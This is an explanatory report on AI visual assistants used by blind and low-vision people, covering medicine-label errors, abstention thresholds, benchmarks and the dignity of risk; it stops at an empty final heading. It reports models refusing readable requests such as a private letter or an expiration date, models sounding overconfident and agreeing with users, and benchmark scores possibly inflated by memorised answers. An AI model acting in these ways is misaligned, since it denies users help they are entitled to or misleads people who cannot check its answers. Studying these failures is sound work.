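# Safety of AI visual assistants used by blind and low-vision people

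## How blind people use AI visual assistants, and why errors are hard to check

A visual assistant is an app, phone feature or pair of glasses that uses AI to describe what a camera or screen shows and to answer questions about it. Blind and low-vision people use these assistants to read labels and letters, identify objects, check their clothes and find their way. For example, a person can photograph a medicine box with a phone and, a few seconds later, hear a fluent synthetic voice give the drug's name, strength and directions. The answer may well be right, but if the photograph was blurred and the assistant gives the strength as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, the person cannot tell from the voice that the answer is wrong.

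Recent studies report AI visual assistants getting both the doses and the names of medicines wrong. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and collected two weeks of everyday use from each of them between October and December 2024. The app's errors included wrong medicine doses, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 users in March 2025. One respondent had heard "completely different names of medicines than what is printed on the packet." Another became suspicious only because a prescription was taking too long to run out, and phoned the pharmacy.

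### Who the users are and what they ask for

Blind and low-vision users include people with no usable sight and people with some usable sight that glasses do not correct. Of the 20 people in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 13 identified as blind and seven as having low vision, but only six reported perceiving no light. Others could tell light from dark, had lost the center or the edge of their field of view, or saw poorly at night. Donald Overton, a US Army veteran who testified to Congress about his AI glasses on December 1, 2026, is totally blind in one eye and has limited vision in the other (Nieberg, *A blind Gulf War veteran calls on Congress to expand access*, 2026). Remaining sight matters for safety because it gives people a way to check the assistant's answers that totally blind people lack, such as making out the color of a box or a headline under magnification.

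Most requests are mundane. The most common goal in the diary study was identifying something (about 21% of uses, adjusted for heavy users), followed by reading text or numbers (14%) and judging a visible feature such as color or ripeness (9%). Participants gave no goal for another 22%. Two thirds of the uses took place in someone's home. One participant asked whether a sausage was cooked. Another had left old furniture by the sidewalk for collection and asked whether a patch of dirt was visible there, to find out if the furniture was gone. In 375 of 551 uses, the person asked at least one question after the first description.

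Garg and colleagues asked people which tasks they would leave to AI and which to a human helper. About two thirds said they would wholly or mostly use AI to read a food label or identify a toiletry, and 45% said the same of a medication label. Yet more than half of them leaned toward human help when safety mattered most. Privacy probably explains part of this apparent inconsistency, since 56% preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most, and medication labels are private as well as dangerous to misread. The sample was not typical of blind people in general. All respondents lived in the United States, used a screen reader (software that speaks what is on a screen) and already used AI regularly, and more than 80% had a university degree.

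### From volunteers to camera glasses

Before software could describe photographs, sighted people described them for blind users. VizWiz, a research app from about 2010, sent a blind person's photo and question to helpers online, who often took a while to reply. It was the forerunner of remote sighted assistance, in which a sighted volunteer or paid agent sees the user's camera by video call. Be My Eyes, which launched in January 2015, connected users to volunteers this way, while Aira, a commercial service from the same decade, employs trained agents. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-AI Collaboration for Remote Sighted Assistance* that volunteers are not always available and that users can put too much trust in a volunteer's subjective remarks, which Aira's agents learn to avoid making.

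Companies were also developing automatic recognition. In 2015, the Israeli company OrCam began selling a camera that clips onto eyeglasses and reads print aloud, and Microsoft released its Seeing AI app in July 2017. These early products had a separate function for each task, such as reading print, scanning barcodes or identifying banknotes. Users could point the camera and listen, but could not ask follow-up questions about the picture.

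Multimodal AI models, which take images or video together with text or speech and answer in language, made that possible. Be My Eyes launched Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023, according to the company's timeline in *Making the world more accessible*. A person could now photograph a refrigerator shelf and ask which jar was the mustard. In December 2024, OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's voice mode, so a user could keep the camera running and talk about the scene.

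Smart glasses let blind people use a visual assistant without holding a phone. The Dutch company Envision began selling AI glasses to blind people in 2020, but the Ray-Ban Meta glasses were a mass-market product, and Be My Eyes announced a partnership with Meta in September 2024. By May 2026, wearers could call a named friend by voice or set one button to request a description of their surroundings, according to Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026). The glasses also gave access to Aira's agents and to OOrion, an app that guides the wearer toward an object with live audio and detects obstacles. Functions like these come close to the role of orientation and mobility skills, the techniques blind people learn in order to travel safely, including the use of a cane or guide dog. A reviewer for the American Foundation for the Blind, whom Nieberg cites, judged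 in 2025 that Meta's glasses could not replace a white cane.

### How many people use them in late 2026

Be My Eyes (2026) announced on March 12, 2026 that it had passed one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers. Its chief executive, Mike Buckley, said in an interview for Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* that the app was gaining around 16,000 new users a month. At that rate, it would have about 1.15 million users in December. These user totals count everyone who signed up for the app, including people who only call volunteers, so they are an upper limit on the number who use its AI.

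Köver's *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* (2026) put the number of Meta's AI glasses at more than 7 million worldwide, but that counts all buyers, sighted or blind. More than 130,000 US veterans who are legally blind (a threshold that many people with some sight meet) became eligible for a free pair under a program described in Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026). That figure does not show how many have received glasses. Meta handed out 500 pairs at a veterans' convention in early August, according to WFTV's *Meta unveils AI-powered glasses to help blind veterans navigate daily life* (2026). The same month, it gave Vision Ireland 15,000 pairs, enough to offer one to every blind or low-vision adult the organization supports, according to Ben's *15.000 Smart Glasses für Blinde und Sehbehinderte* (2026).

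One million users is about 0.3% of the 340 million people worldwide whom Be My Eyes estimates to be blind or have low vision. Envision's founders think there is a real limit to how many people these assistants can reach. Their app also reached nearly a million people, then barely grew. *All we had, as far as we could* (Karthik, 2026) explains that most blind people have to deal with poverty, unemployment and lack of basic access first. Envision will stop active development on December 31, 2026 unless it finds a partner, and the app's online features will then wind down. If that happens, some of its users will have to learn a different assistant that makes different kinds of errors.

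### How a photograph becomes an answer

Developers do not publish every detail of their commercial models, but the common design works roughly as follows. The software resizes the photograph and cuts it into small patches. One part of the model, the image encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents what is in it, such as an edge, part of a letter or a stretch of blue cardboard. The software converts the user's question into numbers in a similar way. A language model then uses both sets of numbers to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A speech synthesizer reads the answer aloud.

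At no point does a separate step have to establish that the print was legible. The model learned its probabilities from an enormous quantity of text and captioned images, and two things therefore shape each word: the pixels, and what usually follows in texts of this sort. Suppose a drug comes in two strengths, and 100 mg appeared three times as often as 200 mg in the training material. For an idealized model the odds combine by multiplication:

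odds of 100 mg over 200 mg = (odds from past text) × (odds from the pixels)

In a sharp photograph of a 200 mg box, the pixels might favor the right number by a thousand to one, which far outweighs the prior odds of three to one for 100 mg. In a badly blurred photograph, the pixels fit both numbers equally well, so the second factor is 1 and the odds stay at three to one. A system that always picks the likelier word will then output 100 mg every time, even for the person holding the 200 mg box. This error is a hallucination, a statement in the answer that nothing in the image supports. It is both wrong and plausible because it came from what is usually printed on such boxes.

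The model could also answer "I can't read the strength." That is one possible output among others, and how often the model gives it depends on its training and the developer's instructions. In late 2024, GPT-4o often did not give this kind of answer. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that it withheld some text it treated as sensitive, but still attempted confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable.

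Listeners also don't normally hear the model's probabilities. A word chosen with 99% probability is spoken in the same voice as one chosen with 55%. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so a well-calibrated assistant that stated 90% confidence would be right nine times in ten. Overconfidence is expressing more certainty than the system's accuracy justifies. For example, "The strength is 100 mg" is unhedged, so it is overconfident whenever the model's accuracy on such photographs is well short of perfect.

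Poor photographs are common. In a study by Garg and colleagues, two thirds of respondents said taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. The study also cites an earlier analysis of 265 photographs of medicine packages from the VizWiz collection, which found that only 46% were legible. Someone who has never seen a photograph may also have little idea how to fix a bad one. One respondent said, "how to deal with photos completely escapes us."

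### What checks remain

A sighted person who gets the same wrong answer can usually check it in a second by reading the box, without relying on the AI. A blind person asked the AI because they couldn't read the box. Some people with low vision can partly check the answer with a magnifier and good light, though they may also be unable to read the small print on a medicine label.

Users can still check an answer against another app, another photo, another sense or another person. How well this works depends on the object. Respondents in Garg and colleagues' study reported that garlic powder was identified as turmeric, an error they could catch by smell. They also reported that canned pears were identified as canned peaches, in a household where the husband was very allergic to peaches. Both come in sealed cans, and touching or shaking them wouldn't reliably tell them apart. Two strengths of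 the same drug can also come in boxes of the same size. Context sometimes helps, as it did for a respondent who heard the name of a medicine they had never owned, but it exposes absurd errors far more easily than plausible ones.

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the same assistant again, but this is a weak check. A second photo helps if it is sharper. If it is just as blurred, the model may repeat its first guess, and the repetition can sound like confirmation. Asking again in the same conversation can also feed an earlier mistake back to the model. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built, for example, sent the model the image and the whole conversation so far with each new question, so earlier mistakes became part of the input for the next answer. The wording of the question matters too. "This is the 100 mg one, isn't it?" is more likely than "What strength is this?"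 to prompt sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user or confirm what the user seems to want.

Checking an answer with a second app is a better test. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) switched between apps, devices and functions within one app, though this did not always resolve their doubt. The user can't tell which app is wrong when two disagree, and even two that agree may run on the same model and could share an error. Some participants also occasionally asked sighted people, more to learn the AI's limits than to check a particular answer.

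Asking a sighted person is still the strongest check for many tasks, but it is uncommon. More than half of the respondents to a survey by Garg and colleagues said they rarely or never verified product descriptions this way. Nearly half already needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and most needed two or three photographs. Calling a helper would add to that time and give up the privacy that led many of them to use AI.

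### Four outcomes and the harm they can do

An assistant's reply to a question about the medicine box can be correct, wrong, an abstention or a refusal. A reply with the right drug but the wrong dose counts as wrong, since the user may act on the false part. The assistant abstains when the image does not contain enough evidence, as when the label is out of focus or faces away from the camera. It refuses when the print is readable but a rule, such as one on faces or private data, stops it from giving the information.

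Abstentions and refusals sound alike but call for opposite responses. A better photograph may solve the problem after an abstention but not after a refusal, so a user who keeps retaking the photograph after a refusal is wasting effort. Researchers do not always separate the two. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted both as "abstained," which came to 10.8% of answerable questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) told the people labeling its photographs to distinguish images too poor to use from questions that the image cannot answer. Both would be grounds for abstention by the definitions here.

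A correct reply can still leave out what the user needs to know. Garg and colleagues' respondents reported missing critical information more often than any other fault, for example "beans" with no mention of which kind. A University of Maryland study found that Be My AI often gives long answers instead of the specific detail a user needs (Mirchandani, *AI can describe a picture*, 2026).

The most obvious danger of a wrong answer is physical harm, such as when someone takes the wrong dose, eats an allergen or misses a step. A single misread digit can cause financial harm, and participants in the diary study used the app to read tax documents and letters about pay. Social harm is milder, but it also turned up in the survey. One person applied a lotion that the AI had mistaken for a different variety, and had a white cast on their skin until somebody mentioned it.

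When an assistant abstains or refuses to answer, it doesn't mislead the user, but the user then has to take more photographs, find a helper or leave a letter unread. Each of these reduces the independence that the assistant was meant to provide. A refusal meant to protect privacy can even reduce it, because if the assistant won't read a private letter, the user's remaining way to learn its contents is to show it to someone else.

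## When an assistant should answer and when it should decline: the reasoning about costs

An assistant that has only a blurred photograph of a medicine box can give its best guess or abstain. Either choice can leave the user worse off, so the better one depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much each outcome matters. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the basic rule for this choice to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

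### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of acting on a wrong one, and R the cost of getting no answer. All the costs and benefits are on the same scale. Answering brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, while abstaining costs R for certain. Answering is therefore better when

pB − (1 − p)H > −R

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + H) > H − R, and so

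p > (H − R) / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which rises with the harm of acting on a wrong answer and falls with the harm of getting no answer. If getting no answer is at least as bad as acting on a wrong one, the threshold is zero or lower and the assistant should always guess. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula with B set to 1.

The formula also helps explain why models guess so readily. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else sets H and R to zero, so the threshold is also zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of ten popular AI benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know." The paper proposes that tests state a threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected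 score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

So far the formula assumes that the user acts on every wrong answer, but people catch some errors first. Let d be the chance that the user catches an error before acting, and V the cost of catching it, such as a minute with a magnifier or a call to a pharmacy. The expected cost of a wrong answer is then

(1 − d)H + dV

and this replaces H in the threshold.

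Earlier models of people working with AI also allow for checking, but they usually assume the person can use their own judgment instead. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task unaided at some cost. A blind person holding a printed box often can't read the label unaided. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) is closer to this situation because in its model, the chance of detecting an error depends on how much effort the worker puts into checking.

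### A medicine box and a shirt

Suppose that B = 10, H = 200, R = 5 and V = 1 for a question about a dose. These numbers and the values of d in the table are invented for illustration. Abstaining is worth −5 in every row.

| How the user can check the dose | d | Expected cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Value of answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the box at a glance | 0.9 | 20.9 | 0.51 | +3.8 |
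| Has a check that works half the time | 0.5 | 100.5 | 0.86 | −12.1 |
| Has no check | 0 | 200 | 0.93 | −32 |

At 80% confidence, the assistant should answer the sighted user in the first row and decline to answer the blind user in the last row, even though the photograph, the model and its confidence are the same. A company that tested the assistant only with sighted people could reasonably choose a confidence threshold near 0.5, and the assistant would then give blind users many answers that are worse for them than no answer.

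A low d is realistic for doses, because a misread dose usually sounds as plausible as the right one. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) note in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* that the available checks are often time-consuming. Slow checks raise V and probably lower d, since people skip checks that are too much trouble.

For the color of a shirt, where an error means a mismatched outfit, H falls to 8. If the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for a user who cannot check at all falls to 0.17, so even a poor guess is better than no answer. If the user catches half of such errors, the threshold drops below zero. But if the shirt is for a job interview and H is 40, the threshold with no check goes back up to 0.70.

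The assistant can also answer with a warning. In this model, a warning works by raising d, so its value depends on whether the user has some way to check the answer. If the warning raises d from 0 to 0.9, the 80% answer becomes worth giving, but if it raises d only to 0.5, abstaining is still better. A warning also makes people check correct answers, and the formula omits that cost because it includes V only when there is an error to catch. If each check costs 4 instead of 1 and the user checks every answer, the threshold at d = 0.9 rises to 0.63.

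An assistant can also answer part of a question and decline the rest. The model may be 99% confident in the drug's name, which is in large print, but only 80% confident in the strength. For the user who can't check the answer, the threshold is 93%, so only the name clears it. The assistant should give the name and tell the user that the strength is unreadable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term "behavioral calibration" for giving the most useful response that clears the stated threshold.

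### Selective prediction: trading coverage for fewer errors

Selective prediction implements this kind of rule in software. The system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. Researchers measure the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold normally reduces both.

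Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, measured how keeping the error rate low reduces coverage, the share of questions a model answers. They ran four models of the time on about 106,000 questions about photographs. The best, CLIP-ViL, got 70% right when it had to answer everything. When they used the model's probability for its own answer as the confidence score and capped errors at 1%, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions. Training a small additional network to predict whether each answer was right raised that to nearly 16%. A perfect selector, one that withheld only wrong answers, would have reached about 66%, so most of the coverage was lost because the confidence scores did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

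They also gave the models one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for an error. For penalties of 1, 10 and 100, the formula above gives thresholds of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99. The models answered 74–82% of questions at a penalty of 1, 26–40% at 10 and 5–11% at 100. At a penalty of 100, CLIP-ViL lost an average of 21.6 points per question when it always answered and gained 0.08 with the trained selector.

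Those models are long obsolete, but photographs taken by blind people remain difficult for newer ones. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. Each model cropped the part of the image that supported its answer. A smaller model then scored whether the answer was right, whether the crop showed the relevant area and whether the crop supported the answer. On a test of fine detail in high-resolution photographs, Gemini could answer 95% of questions with errors capped at 5%. On the VizWiz questions from blind users, Gemini could answer only 8.1% and o3 11.7%, even with errors capped at 20%. When an ordinary model was simply asked to rate each answer from 0 to 100, none of the VizWiz questions could be answered within the same 20% cap.

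An error rate of 20% is far too high for reading a medicine box. If the confidence scores were well calibrated, a threshold of 0.93 would keep errors below 7% of the answers given, but coverage would be even lower than at the 20% error rate. For now, an assistant strict enough for doses that nobody else checks would probably abstain on most of the photographs blind people take. That serious drawback is a reason to vary the threshold with the question instead of applying the strictest one to everything.

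Thresholds also need testing on photographs like the ones users will take. Whitehead and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on one part of their data worked about as well on another. But *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) reports that thresholds do not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of images and questions. A developer who tunes an assistant on sharp, well-framed pictures therefore can't assume the same error rate on blurred ones.

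### Costs the assistant cannot see

One objection to strict thresholds is that they ignore what users lose when the assistant abstains. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States, all of whom mainly used screen readers. They valued AI partly because it spared them routine requests to family and friends and let them keep some matters private. When an assistant abstains, they can end up having to ask someone again. For someone who needs medicine at night and has nobody to call, R might be 50 instead of 5, which would lower the threshold with no check from 0.93 to 0.71.

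R also depends on how the assistant abstains. "The label is out of focus, so hold the phone farther away" may delay the user by ten seconds, while "I can't help with that" may end the attempt. Even a short wait can matter to a person who is walking, so silence isn't automatically safe. One participant in *Sighted by Default* (2025), a study of live AI assistance, warned that "even a little bit of delay can be fatal."

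People also value these outcomes differently. Dey and colleagues' participants were happy to let AI draft emails but preferred a human for financial, medical and navigation-critical information. But many of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed would let AI read a medication label. Both choices are reasonable if people differ in whether they mind the risk or the loss of privacy more.

The assistant has little information about how much a mistake would harm the user or whether the user could catch it. A photograph of a shirt doesn't show that its owner has an interview, and a general-purpose chatbot may have no information about whether the user is blind or has a magnifier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that penalties based on real harms would be impractical, because they depend on the problem, the application and the user group. Lei and colleagues estimated a cost for each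 of 15,000 text questions, using language models as judges and people to check a sample. But these costs depend only on the question, not on the user's ability to catch a mistake.

A user could state the stakes ("this is for my daughter, so don't guess"), but language models have responded poorly to such information. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, multiple-choice questions on which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Declining was always the best move, but the models declined only 6–42% of the time. They declined 93–99% of the time when the same payoffs were presented as a plain gamble, so they could do the reasoning but did not apply it when answering questions. Moon found a similar gap in November 2026 in 12 versions of small open models. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely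 changed how often they abstained, but adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. All these tests were text-only, and Moon's models were much smaller than those in leading products.

Better models alone may not fix this. In Lei and colleagues' tests, published in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But Gemini scored higher when the scoring counted each error at its estimated cost, because it declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

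A more dependable design keeps the threshold outside the model, in separate software that compares a confidence score with the limit for that kind of question. Moon also tested this design. It prevented coverage from rising as the threshold rose, but its performance depended on calibration. When the scores were calibrated on one set of questions and used on another, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply offering the model the answer "I abstain."

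### Paternalism and the dignity of risk

Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much risk the user may take. Other people have long made that decision for disabled people. In *The Right to Live in the World*, a study of American law, the blind legal scholar tenBroek (1966) argued that actual physical limits often had little to do with whether disabled people could go out in public, and that public attitudes mattered more, including a concern for "keeping the disabled out of harm's way." He compared the resulting confinement to house arrest.

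The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), which is about people with intellectual disabilities, not blindness. Perske had visited Sweden and Denmark, where members of youth clubs had to find their own way home across Stockholm and factory workers operated heavy presses. He accepts that some of them might get hurt and concludes that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety." Garland-Thomson's *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk* (2022) interprets Perske's "risk" as the exercise of autonomy, which disability-rights law later protected.

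For visual assistants, the argument is that a blind adult may prefer an 80% guess to no answer, and a company should not withhold it. The argument is stronger if the assistant gives sighted people the same guess. Perske thought it dehumanizing to alter a task for disabled workers who could already do it as safely as anyone else. This is a good argument against a blanket rule that blind users get fewer answers, but a weaker one against a threshold based on d, since d depends on the object as well as the person. For example, a blind cook can smell whether a jar contains garlic powder, and so needs no more protection from a wrong answer than a sighted cook does.

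The main reply is that people can choose to take a risk only if they know about it. Perske's workers could see the press come down. One Swedish workshop employed 15 deaf men and adolescents on heavy lathes, and because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, the foreman taught them to watch for the signs. A blind person who hears an unhedged "100 mg" has no such signal and may not realize there is a risk. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who warns that assistants that don't say when they lack evidence risk "making people less independent by giving them something they cannot trust."

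The two positions are largely compatible. Under both, the assistant can offer a guess but should not present it as fact. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that a fixed choice between answering and abstaining doesn't work well because nobody knows the user's tolerance for risk in advance, so their system produces a score instead. Dey and colleagues recommend a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, which the user could turn on or the context could trigger. Both ideas need accurate confidence estimates. If an assistant reports 80% confidence when reading medication doses but is right only half the time, it misleads the user about the risk of relying on its answers.

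The dignity of risk also covers only the risks people take for themselves. A parent who measures a child's medicine is taking a risk on the child's behalf, so the case for caution is stronger, though it is equally strong for sighted parents.

A setting that users control would still need a default. When the user cannot check a dose, the trade-off in the example favors declining first and explaining why, then giving a clearly labeled guess to anyone who asks for it.

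## What tests of models show on the photos and questions of blind people

The thresholds in the last section are useful only to someone who knows how often a model is right about photos taken by blind people, which the standard image tests do not measure. Hildebrandt reports that Anders Søgaard and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen reviewed each of these tests and repeatedly found similar material. Sighted people had usually taken the pictures for ordinary purposes and shared them online. The pictures showed their subject plainly, and the questions were brief, often in English and easy to answer.

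Testing a model on sharp pictures with the object in the middle leaves out what many of Garg and colleagues' respondents called the hardest part of the task. If every question can be answered from the picture, a model also loses no points for always guessing, so its score doesn't show what it would do if a label were out of frame. *@BENCH* (2025), which proposes tests for assistive technology, similarly criticizes general benchmarks for putting broad applicability ahead of what visually impaired people need. Garg and colleagues note that even researchers who had blind people's photographs often set the poor ones aside as edge cases, although these make up a significant portion of the photographs blind people take.

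### Photographs that blind people took

The main exception is the VizWiz dataset, which grew out of the research app of the same name. According to *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer video benchmark mostly about walking, VizWiz holds 31,173 photographs, each with a question that a blind user spoke aloud. Many of the photographs are blurred or badly framed, and some do not show what the person asked about. The questions are conversational, such as "Do this tie and shirt match?"

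Ten crowd workers answered each question in a word or two, and researchers usually take the most common answer as the correct one. A question counts as unanswerable if most of the workers marked the photo as unsuitable or the question as unanswerable.

The photographs in VizWiz date from before 2018. Some apps have since begun to coach users while they aim the camera, so today's photographs may be somewhat better. Most of the results below still come from VizWiz, because few other collections of blind people's photographs are nearly as large.

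### Scores on everyday tasks

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) bases its choice of tests on a survey of 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment. The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, found that 87% of respondents used AI as a visual assistant or would consider it, 9% would not, and the rest were unsure. Respondents complained most about inaccuracy, often because they struggled to verify what the AI had told them. They also reported trouble with handwriting, Braille, currency and signs, and with shadows that the AI mistook for obstacles.

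The team turned the answers into five tasks and tested 13 models, though not every model on every task. All 13 were openly available and small (up to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model), and nearly all dated from 2024.

| Task | Test material | Models | Lowest to highest score | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a photo | 500 VizWiz photos | 10 | 70.9–81.0 | Paligemma |
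| Describe a photo with culture-specific content | 324 VizWiz photos | 10 | 47.4–76.9 | Qwen2-VL |
| Answer a question in English | VizWiz questions | 10 | 40.2–75.6 | Paligemma |
| Answer it in another language | 500 questions in 34 languages | 10 | 16.9–44.9 | Qwen2-VL |
| Transcribe Braille | 3,009 sentences | 8 | 2.0–73.8 | Qwen2-VL |
| Name an everyday object in a video | 880 clips | 7 | 52.2–69.8 | Qwen2-VL |
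| Name an assistive device in a video | 156 clips | 7 | 20.8–44.2 | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |
| Describe an object's features in a video | 98 videos | 7 | 56.0–78.2 | LLaVA-Video |
| Say where an object is in a video | same videos | 7 | 46.3–64.1 | VideoChat-Flash |
| Respond to a question the video cannot answer | same videos | 7 | 7.7–17.7 | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |

All the scores have a maximum of 100, but they use different metrics. For example, the description scores measure how closely a caption matches the image and human captions. In the video tasks, another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 3, so a half-right answer earned partial credit. Readers can safely compare models within a row, and rows that use the same metric, but not a Braille score with a video score.

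The description scores look respectable, but they don't show how many descriptions are too generic to be useful. One model described a photograph of a South Korean 500-won coin, which has a red-crowned crane on it, as "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight." This is accurate but useless to someone who wants to know what money they are holding. The researchers read the two best models' captions for culture-specific photographs and found that about a third were accurate but generic in this way.

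The models had much more trouble recognizing assistive devices than ordinary household objects. One model mistook a liquid level indicator, which signals to a blind person that a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. Another often labeled Braille readers and audiobook players as generic electronics, such as remote controls. The pictures used to train models rarely include these devices, even though many blind and low-vision people have them at home.

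Seven of the eight models scored below 10 on Braille, and one model's response to a page of Braille was that the text already appeared to be in English. The researchers then trained one of the failing models, Llama 3.2, on Braille sentences, and its score rose from 8.5 to about 85, with most of the gain coming from the first 30,000 examples. They had generated the Braille images by computer and added flaws typical of blind people's photographs, so photographs of real embossed pages could still be harder to read.

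Every model did worse when the question was not in English. Even Qwen2-VL, the best of them, scored only 35 to 49 in each of the other languages. Scores were about as low for widely spoken languages as for rare ones. Part of the drop came from models replying in English, which doesn't help a blind person who doesn't speak it.

Paligemma's score fell furthest, from 75.6 in English to 16.9, and the reason lies in the training data. The developers of the two models that did best in English had trained them on VizWiz questions. Karamolegkou and colleagues also found a photograph of a blank CD for which one of the human reference answers was mistakenly "blanket." Two models they examined closely answered "blanket" in several languages, which they took as a sign of memorization. The VizWiz questions have been public for years and commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so a high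 VizWiz score for any recent model may partly reflect answers that were in its training data.

None of these 13 models is a good stand-in for the much larger models behind leading visual assistants in 2026. The tasks were based on what users said they needed, so they will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

### When the picture does not hold the answer

The models scored lowest on questions about things that the video did not show (last row of the table), and none scored above 18. The right response to these questions was that there was not enough information, but one model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel with illegible writing. Telling the models to express uncertainty where needed helped only a little. Some improved modestly, while others also began to express uncertainty about questions they could have answered.

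Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, studied the same problem in more detail. They took 600 VizWiz questions, 230 of which crowd workers had judged unanswerable, and collected full-sentence answers from six models. Two were commercial models, an early version of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images and powered Be My AI at the time. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt in which they explained that the user was blind or had low vision, listed what makes a question unanswerable (a photo that is too blurry, too dark or badly framed, or text that is not visible) and told the model to abstain in those cases.

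| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions: default | With the instruction | Abstained on answerable questions: default | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 26% | 36% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% | 8% | 32% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% | 4% | 40% |

(The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the precision and recall that Huh and colleagues give. A separate breakdown in the same paper puts GPT-4V's default rates at 59% and 38%, so its figures are less certain than the others.)

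By default, four of the six models answered at least 84% of the questions that had no answer. Adding a single paragraph of instructions greatly reduced this, which suggests that the models could often detect an inadequate photo but did not act on it unprompted. The instructions also led to the loss of some good answers. LLaVA gained more than it lost, with 60 more correct abstentions per hundred unanswerable questions and 18 more lost answers per hundred answerable ones. GPT-4V, which already abstained often, gained only 6 correct abstentions and lost 10 answers by the same measures. Whether the added abstentions justify the lost answers depends on the question, as it did with the medicine box and the shirt.

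Two other methods worked less well. In one, the model reviewed its own answer, listed the problems and wrote a new version. This raised Qwen-VL-Chat's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 42% to 62%, but made GPT-4V abstain less often. In the other, the researchers collected five answers to the same question and had GPT-4 pick the most consistent one, which changed little for most models. This method can also be dangerous, because it hides disagreement that would warn the user not to act on any of the answers. When a user asked which side turns off the oven, Gemini answered "left" twice, "right" twice, and once that the image was too blurry, even with the instruction to abstain.

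The percentages above also depend on a contestable judgment about which questions are unanswerable. Huh and colleagues hired 20 people with experience in describing images for blind people, and these experts answered 99 of the 230 questions the crowd had called unanswerable. For one photograph of a spice cabinet, most of the crowd judged the question unanswerable, while the expert read out celery salt, oregano and several other jars and mentioned that some labels were hidden. The experts also failed to answer 61 of the 370 questions the crowd had thought answerable. The two groups thus disagreed on 27% of the questions, and some of the "correct" abstentions in the table would have left a user without an answer that a careful helper could have given.

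The study also defined abstention broadly. It counted an answer as an abstention if any sentence in it expressed an inability to answer, even if another sentence offered a guess. GPT-4V often did both. For example, it suggested that a jar might be pasta sauce and added that the label was not fully legible. Such a reply may serve the user better than a guess with no caveat or no guess at all. GPT-4V also answered a question about an expiration date with "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request." The study counted this as an abstention too, although it sounds more like a refusal.

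Shorter, more confident answers are not safer just because they are easier to listen to. The blind raters in the study found answers from every source plausible, including Gemini's. Sighted raters who could see the image marked Gemini's answers down for incorrect information.

### Blur, framing and rotation

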